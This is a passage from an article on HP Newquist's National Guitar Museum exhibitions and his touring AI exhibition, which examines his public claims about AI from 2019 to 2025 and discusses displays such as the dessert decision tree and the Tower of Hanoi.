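Newquist founded the National Guitar Museum in May 2008 and presented it to the public in August 2010. The museum has a collection but shows it only in touring exhibitions at other museums. Vintage Guitar (2021) identifies Newquist as the museum's executive director, a post he still holds. According to his biography, he curated the guitar exhibitions, but the museum's list of curators names Maloof and Prown. Perhaps all three share the work, with Newquist in overall charge.

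The first exhibition, "GUITAR: The Instrument That Rocked the World", previewed in Bridgeport, Connecticut, from February 2011 and launched nationally in Orlando that June. By October 2022 it had completed 30 runs at 29 museums, many of them science centres. Guitars suit science centres because museums can use them to explain sound and materials with objects visitors already like. A second exhibition, "Medieval to Metal", presents the guitar's development to art museums. It opened in Wisconsin in 2015 and reached New Zealand and Australia in 2024.

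In 2012 the museum said it expected to choose one American city as its permanent home once its tours ended. By 2024 it had still not chosen one, and said this was because the tours were continuing. It has kept adding exhibitions in the meantime, so it seems less committed to a permanent building than it was in 2012.

The newest exhibition is "Shape Shifting: The GUITAR as Modern ARTifact", about the design of the electric guitar since the 1930s. An acoustic guitar needs its hollow body to make the strings loud enough, but an electric guitar picks up the strings' vibration with magnets and sends the signal to an amplifier, so its makers were much freer to vary the body. The exhibition follows the shapes, materials and colours they tried. It opened at the Museum of Texas Tech University in September 2025 and ran at the Kalamazoo Valley Museum in Michigan from January to April 2026.

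"America at the Crossroads" uses the guitar to tell the story of major events in American history and has been touring since 2023. It spent much of 2026 at the Tampa Bay History Center in Florida, then moved to Turtle Bay in Redding, California, where it is due to stay until 28 December.

The museum also depends on the contacts Newquist made as a journalist. Tony Iommi, Steve Howe, Steve Vai and Ritchie Blackmore all gave him interviews and sit on its board of advisers. Since 2010 the museum has given an annual lifetime achievement award, whose recipients include B.B. King, Buddy Guy and Bonnie Raitt. Four of the sixteen awards have gone to the museum's own advisers: Iommi, Liona Boyd, Al Di Meola and, in 2025, Blackmore. Their reputations could justify the award anyway, but the museum gives it partly to honour its friends.

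## What has Newquist told the public about AI since 2019?

Newquist also has a touring exhibition about AI, "Artificial Intelligence: Your Mind & The Machine", from The Relayer Group, the media and education company he heads. Nearly all his public comments on AI since 2019 appear in publicity for it, either on a host museum's website or in a local reporter's preview. These pieces are short and friendly, so they give his opinions but rarely his reasons.

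### The exhibition

The exhibition opened at the Orlando Science Center in Florida on 14 September 2019. In an interview the center published beforehand, Newquist said every large company and government was developing AI, yet very few people knew what it was. He wanted visitors to find AI "real and relevant, not mysterious or frightening", and to think about how it might change the world for good or ill.

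| Venue | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Orlando Science Center | Orlando, Florida | 14 September 2019 – 5 January 2020 |
| Discovery Place Science | Charlotte, North Carolina | On show in February 2021 |
| Museum of History & Industry | Seattle, Washington | 15 October 2022 – 8 January 2023 |
| Museum of Science & History | Memphis, Tennessee | 22 January – 14 May 2023 |
| Museum of Innovation and Science | Schenectady, New York | 27 May – 10 September 2023 |
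| Turtle Bay | Redding, California | 23 September 2023 – 7 January 2024 |
| Museum of Idaho | Idaho Falls, Idaho | 1 February – 4 May 2025 |
| Science Center of Iowa | Des Moines, Iowa | Until 26 April 2026 |
| Cranbrook Institute of Science | Bloomfield Hills, Michigan | 27 September 2026 – 9 May 2027 |

Other stops included one in Catawba, North Carolina, that Microsoft helped launch, according to its undated page *Catawba Science Center*. The Memphis museum probably extended its run, since Memphis Flyer gave 6 May as the last day and the museum's own page gives 14 May. Hosts found local sponsors, including the University at Albany for the Schenectady museum (miSci, 2023) and Boeing in Seattle (Seattle24x7).

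Visitors start with old stories about artificial people, such as the golem of Jewish legend and Frankenstein's monster, then move on to early chess programs and the language models behind today's chatbots. The Cranbrook Institute advertises 30 interactive displays, including a piano that makes anyone sound musical and a program that repaints visitors as portraits. Another machine guesses ages, and a reporter from GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, was pleased with its estimate of 25 to 32.

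The exhibition also covers the industry Newquist once reported on. According to innovationIOWA's *New Science Center exhibit invites visitors to explore how AI works* (2026), the exhibition dates the collapse of the first AI industry to about 1994 and puts the number of failed companies above 300. This account is less precise than *The Brain Makers*, whose count included companies that others had bought, though the reporter may have introduced the imprecision.

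Newquist has had to keep changing the exhibition's contents. In East Idaho News' *New Museum of Idaho exhibit highlights history and evolution of AI*, he said it was the first exhibition his company had to check every day for needed changes. His everyday examples in 2019 were the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, but by 2023 Turtle Bay was advertising the exhibition with a question about ChatGPT. The Cranbrook version includes deepfakes, material on the resources data centres use, and a demo reel of the computer-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood.

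*AI Uncovered at the Cranbrook Institute of Science* (Hobbs, 2026) is a friendly review of this version, with some complaints. Large boxes of text fill the middle of the room, the games are off to the sides, and Hobbs could not find a clear place to start, so she wandered "somewhat aimlessly". She found the text less dense than it looked. She thought the exhibition took a generally positive view of AI while covering the risks, and she would have welcomed a whole exhibition on telling AI-generated photographs from real ones.

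Orlando Science Center called Newquist's exhibition the first travelling exhibition to focus on "the practicality and potential" of AI. AI Decoded's *HP Newquist*, a profile on a documentary's website, makes the broader claim that it was the first touring museum exhibition dedicated to AI. But "AI: More than Human" opened at the Barbican arts centre in London on 16 May 2019, four months before Newquist's, and reached its second venue, in the Dutch city of Groningen, on 6 December. (The Barbican exhibition's dates come from *AI More than Human*, a page by Universal Everything, the studio that made one of the artworks.) Newquist's exhibition was still in Orlando then. It could still count as the first to open as a touring exhibition if the Barbican's London run does not count as part of a tour. Seattle24x7 limited the claim to the United States, which the Barbican's exhibition does not contradict,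 and innovationIOWA's "one of the first" is safer still.

### The dessert tree and the Tower of Hanoi

In Seattle, visitors could choose a dessert by moving a knob down a branching track. Each fork offered two options, and taking one ruled out everything on the other branch. Three forks are enough to separate eight desserts and ten would separate 1,024, so a program can reach a specific answer through a few simple choices, without any information about how the desserts taste.

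Each path down the tree is equivalent to an if-then rule like those in the expert systems of the 1980s. For example, if the visitor wants something cold and does not want fruit, suggest ice cream. Programs can learn such trees from examples by picking the questions that best separate one outcome from another, but a finished tree on a board cannot show that learning process.

The Tower of Hanoi is an old puzzle with three poles and a stack of rings, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another pole, one ring at a time, without ever placing a larger ring on a smaller one. GeekWire's reporter took it as a demonstration of how systematically a computer works, and the solution shows why. To move *n* rings, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare pole, moves the largest ring to the target pole, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. The same steps work for each smaller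 stack, down to a single ring. If T(*n*) is the number of moves, then T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one ring takes one move, the total is 2ⁿ − 1, or seven moves for three rings and 1,023 for ten. A computer can follow the steps to the end of a sequence that long, in which people easily lose their place.

Both displays would have suited an exhibition in 1985. They usefully explain how a program follows a procedure but give little idea of how a neural network learns. Microsoft's page mentions other displays that demonstrate neural networks and prediction.

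Hobbs described two more displays that compare people with machines. One is a wall of nearly identical pumpkins with an odd one out, which AI finds more easily than people do. The other mixes pictures of chihuahuas and blueberry muffins, which are supposed to confuse AI because it lacks the human context to tell them apart. That was a fair illustration when the pictures became an internet joke in 2016, but it is outdated in 2026 because general-purpose models can sort them easily.

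### 2019: "it's still math"

Newquist told the Orlando Science Center that the one thing he wanted every visitor to learn was that all AI is based on mathematics. However smart a program seemed, he said, it had "no ability to think, no awareness, no consciousness". He was arguing against picturing AI as a killer robot like the Terminator or a friendly one like C-3PO.

This describes the machinery correctly. A neural network multiplies and adds very large quantities of numbers, and visitors who expect a brain in a box should know that. But the conclusion about awareness does not follow, because scientists can also describe the firing of a brain cell in equations, and that does not show that brains are unaware.

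Philosophers still disagree about whether a computer could have a mind, but Newquist presented one side of the dispute to museum visitors as "the reality". Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of, which would allow a computer to have one. John Searle argued against this in 1980 with the case of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. His critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system, man and rulebook together.

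He also said that an AI could search thousands of satellite photographs and find new stars in minutes, but that the same AI "doesn't know the difference between a guitar and a gorilla". This was true of a program built only to find stars, but less convincing as a claim about AI in general, because his own exhibition included software that recognised everyday objects.

The exhibition still carries much the same message. Hobbs took from the Cranbrook version the point that AI depends on human knowledge and does not think independently. Language models do learn from enormous amounts of human writing, but AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. AlphaZero fits that message poorly, even though the exhibition credits game-playing programs with helping to revive AI.

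Newquist also said in 2019 that the wrong people could use AI "to create chaos", which he called "a very real concern for the future". He was right, and by 2025 he could illustrate the point in the exhibition with an AI-generated picture that had spread on social media as if it were real. It showed a tearful girl holding a puppy after Hurricane Helene.

### 2021 to 2023: submarines and jobs

In Discovery Place's *Understanding AI and how it is used in our everyday lives* (2021), written for the Charlotte run, Newquist compared asking whether machines can think to asking "whether a submarine can swim". The comparison comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made it in a 1984 talk, "The Threats to Computing Science". The article does not mention him.

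Dijkstra's point was that whether machines can think is irrelevant, just as a submarine gets through the water whether or not anyone calls that swimming. Newquist used the line to correct people who believe that AI can think for itself, which treats the question as a real one with the answer no. Dijkstra's point fits Newquist's 1987 complaint that researchers were preoccupied with the nature of thought better than it fits his flat denial in 2019. It also fits badly with the definition he gave in Seattle in 2022, when he called AI "the attempt by humans to create machines that think like humans", since that would be an odd goal for a whole field if the question were irrelevant.

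His predictions in the Charlotte article were cautious. He said that making AI more aware of the world around it "isn't going to happen in the near future" and that AI was nowhere near able to take over the reader's job. The museum adds, in its own words, that AI could do only the single task its programmers had set.

The single-task claim was already doubtful, since OpenAI's GPT-3, a single language model, could translate, answer questions and do simple sums in 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the exhibition was in Seattle. Today a single general-purpose model can write and test software, solve hard mathematics problems and answer questions about a photograph. The "nowhere near" claim about jobs is also no longer safe to make about programmers.

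Newquist was more careful about the long run than about the near future. When asked, in effect, whether AI could ever become as smart as humans, he said "no one knows", which was a reasonable answer in 2021.

By early 2023 ChatGPT was famous, but Newquist's message had hardly changed. He told a Memphis television reporter that AI was "not yet something that we need to be afraid of", though people needed to understand it in order to work with it, according to Clark's *Artificial intelligence at MoSH*. Raka Nandi, the Memphis museum's director of exhibits, drew a stronger message from the exhibition. She told the Memphis Flyer that AI was only maths and that machines could not mimic human social cues, though chatbots now do so constantly. Newquist had never gone that far. In Charlotte he had said that AI programs recognise patterns so quickly that they appear to mimic human thinking.

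### 2025: DeepSeek and "guardrails"

His most political comments date from late January 2025, just before the Idaho Falls opening, when the chatbot from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was all over the news. Newquist told East Idaho News that it was a "game-changer" and that China was "putting a stake in the ground" in its ability to create AI. Many people said the same that week, but the assessment has held up. Chinese companies have since released many of the strongest models that anyone can download and run.

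He also wanted regulation, though he was no fan of government intervention. "Companies aren't going to self-regulate," he said, because too much money was at stake, and there had to be "some guardrails". In 2019 his remedy for misuse had been a public that understood AI, and now he wanted laws as well.

He did not say what the guardrails should be, and his two examples suggest different answers. He compared AI to nuclear power, which people can use for good or evil. But running a nuclear power plant in the United States requires a federal licence, which is far more government control than "some guardrails" suggests. His other example was fake images like the one of the girl and the puppy. Rules for companies would only partly prevent these, because people can run image generators on their own computers.

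The prediction about companies was too sweeping, because some already had rules of their own. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework a few months later. Both call for stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. But the companies can change these rules themselves. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make leading AI developers disclose such policies, which suggests he did not want to rely on the companies' goodwill either.

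### AI Decoded

Newquist also appears in publicity for *AI Decoded*, a documentary about how generative AI is affecting creative work. AI Decoded's *The New Age of Creativity* lists him as one of eleven "featured voices", along with the Boston Globe reporter Hiawatha Bray and Andrew Lippman of the MIT Media Lab. His profile there calls him "The Dean of AI" and repeats, almost word for word, the claims on his own website about how much he has written. According to the film's publicity, the seeds of AI "were planted almost four decades ago", which is about when Newquist started covering the business and some thirty years after the Dartmouth conference.

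One individual investor paid for the whole project, according to *AI Decoded*, and its makers say they neither advocate nor condemn AI. It is unclear whether they released it. The Film Catalogue's *AI Decoded* lists it as a 90-minute film completed in 2024, while The D-Word's *AI Decoded (Docuseries)* lists it as a series still in production.

Newquist does not appear to have spoken publicly in 2025 or 2026 about whether today's AI investment resembles that of the 1980s, or about catastrophic risk, apart from a passing remark in Idaho Falls that AI holds "peril" as well as potential.
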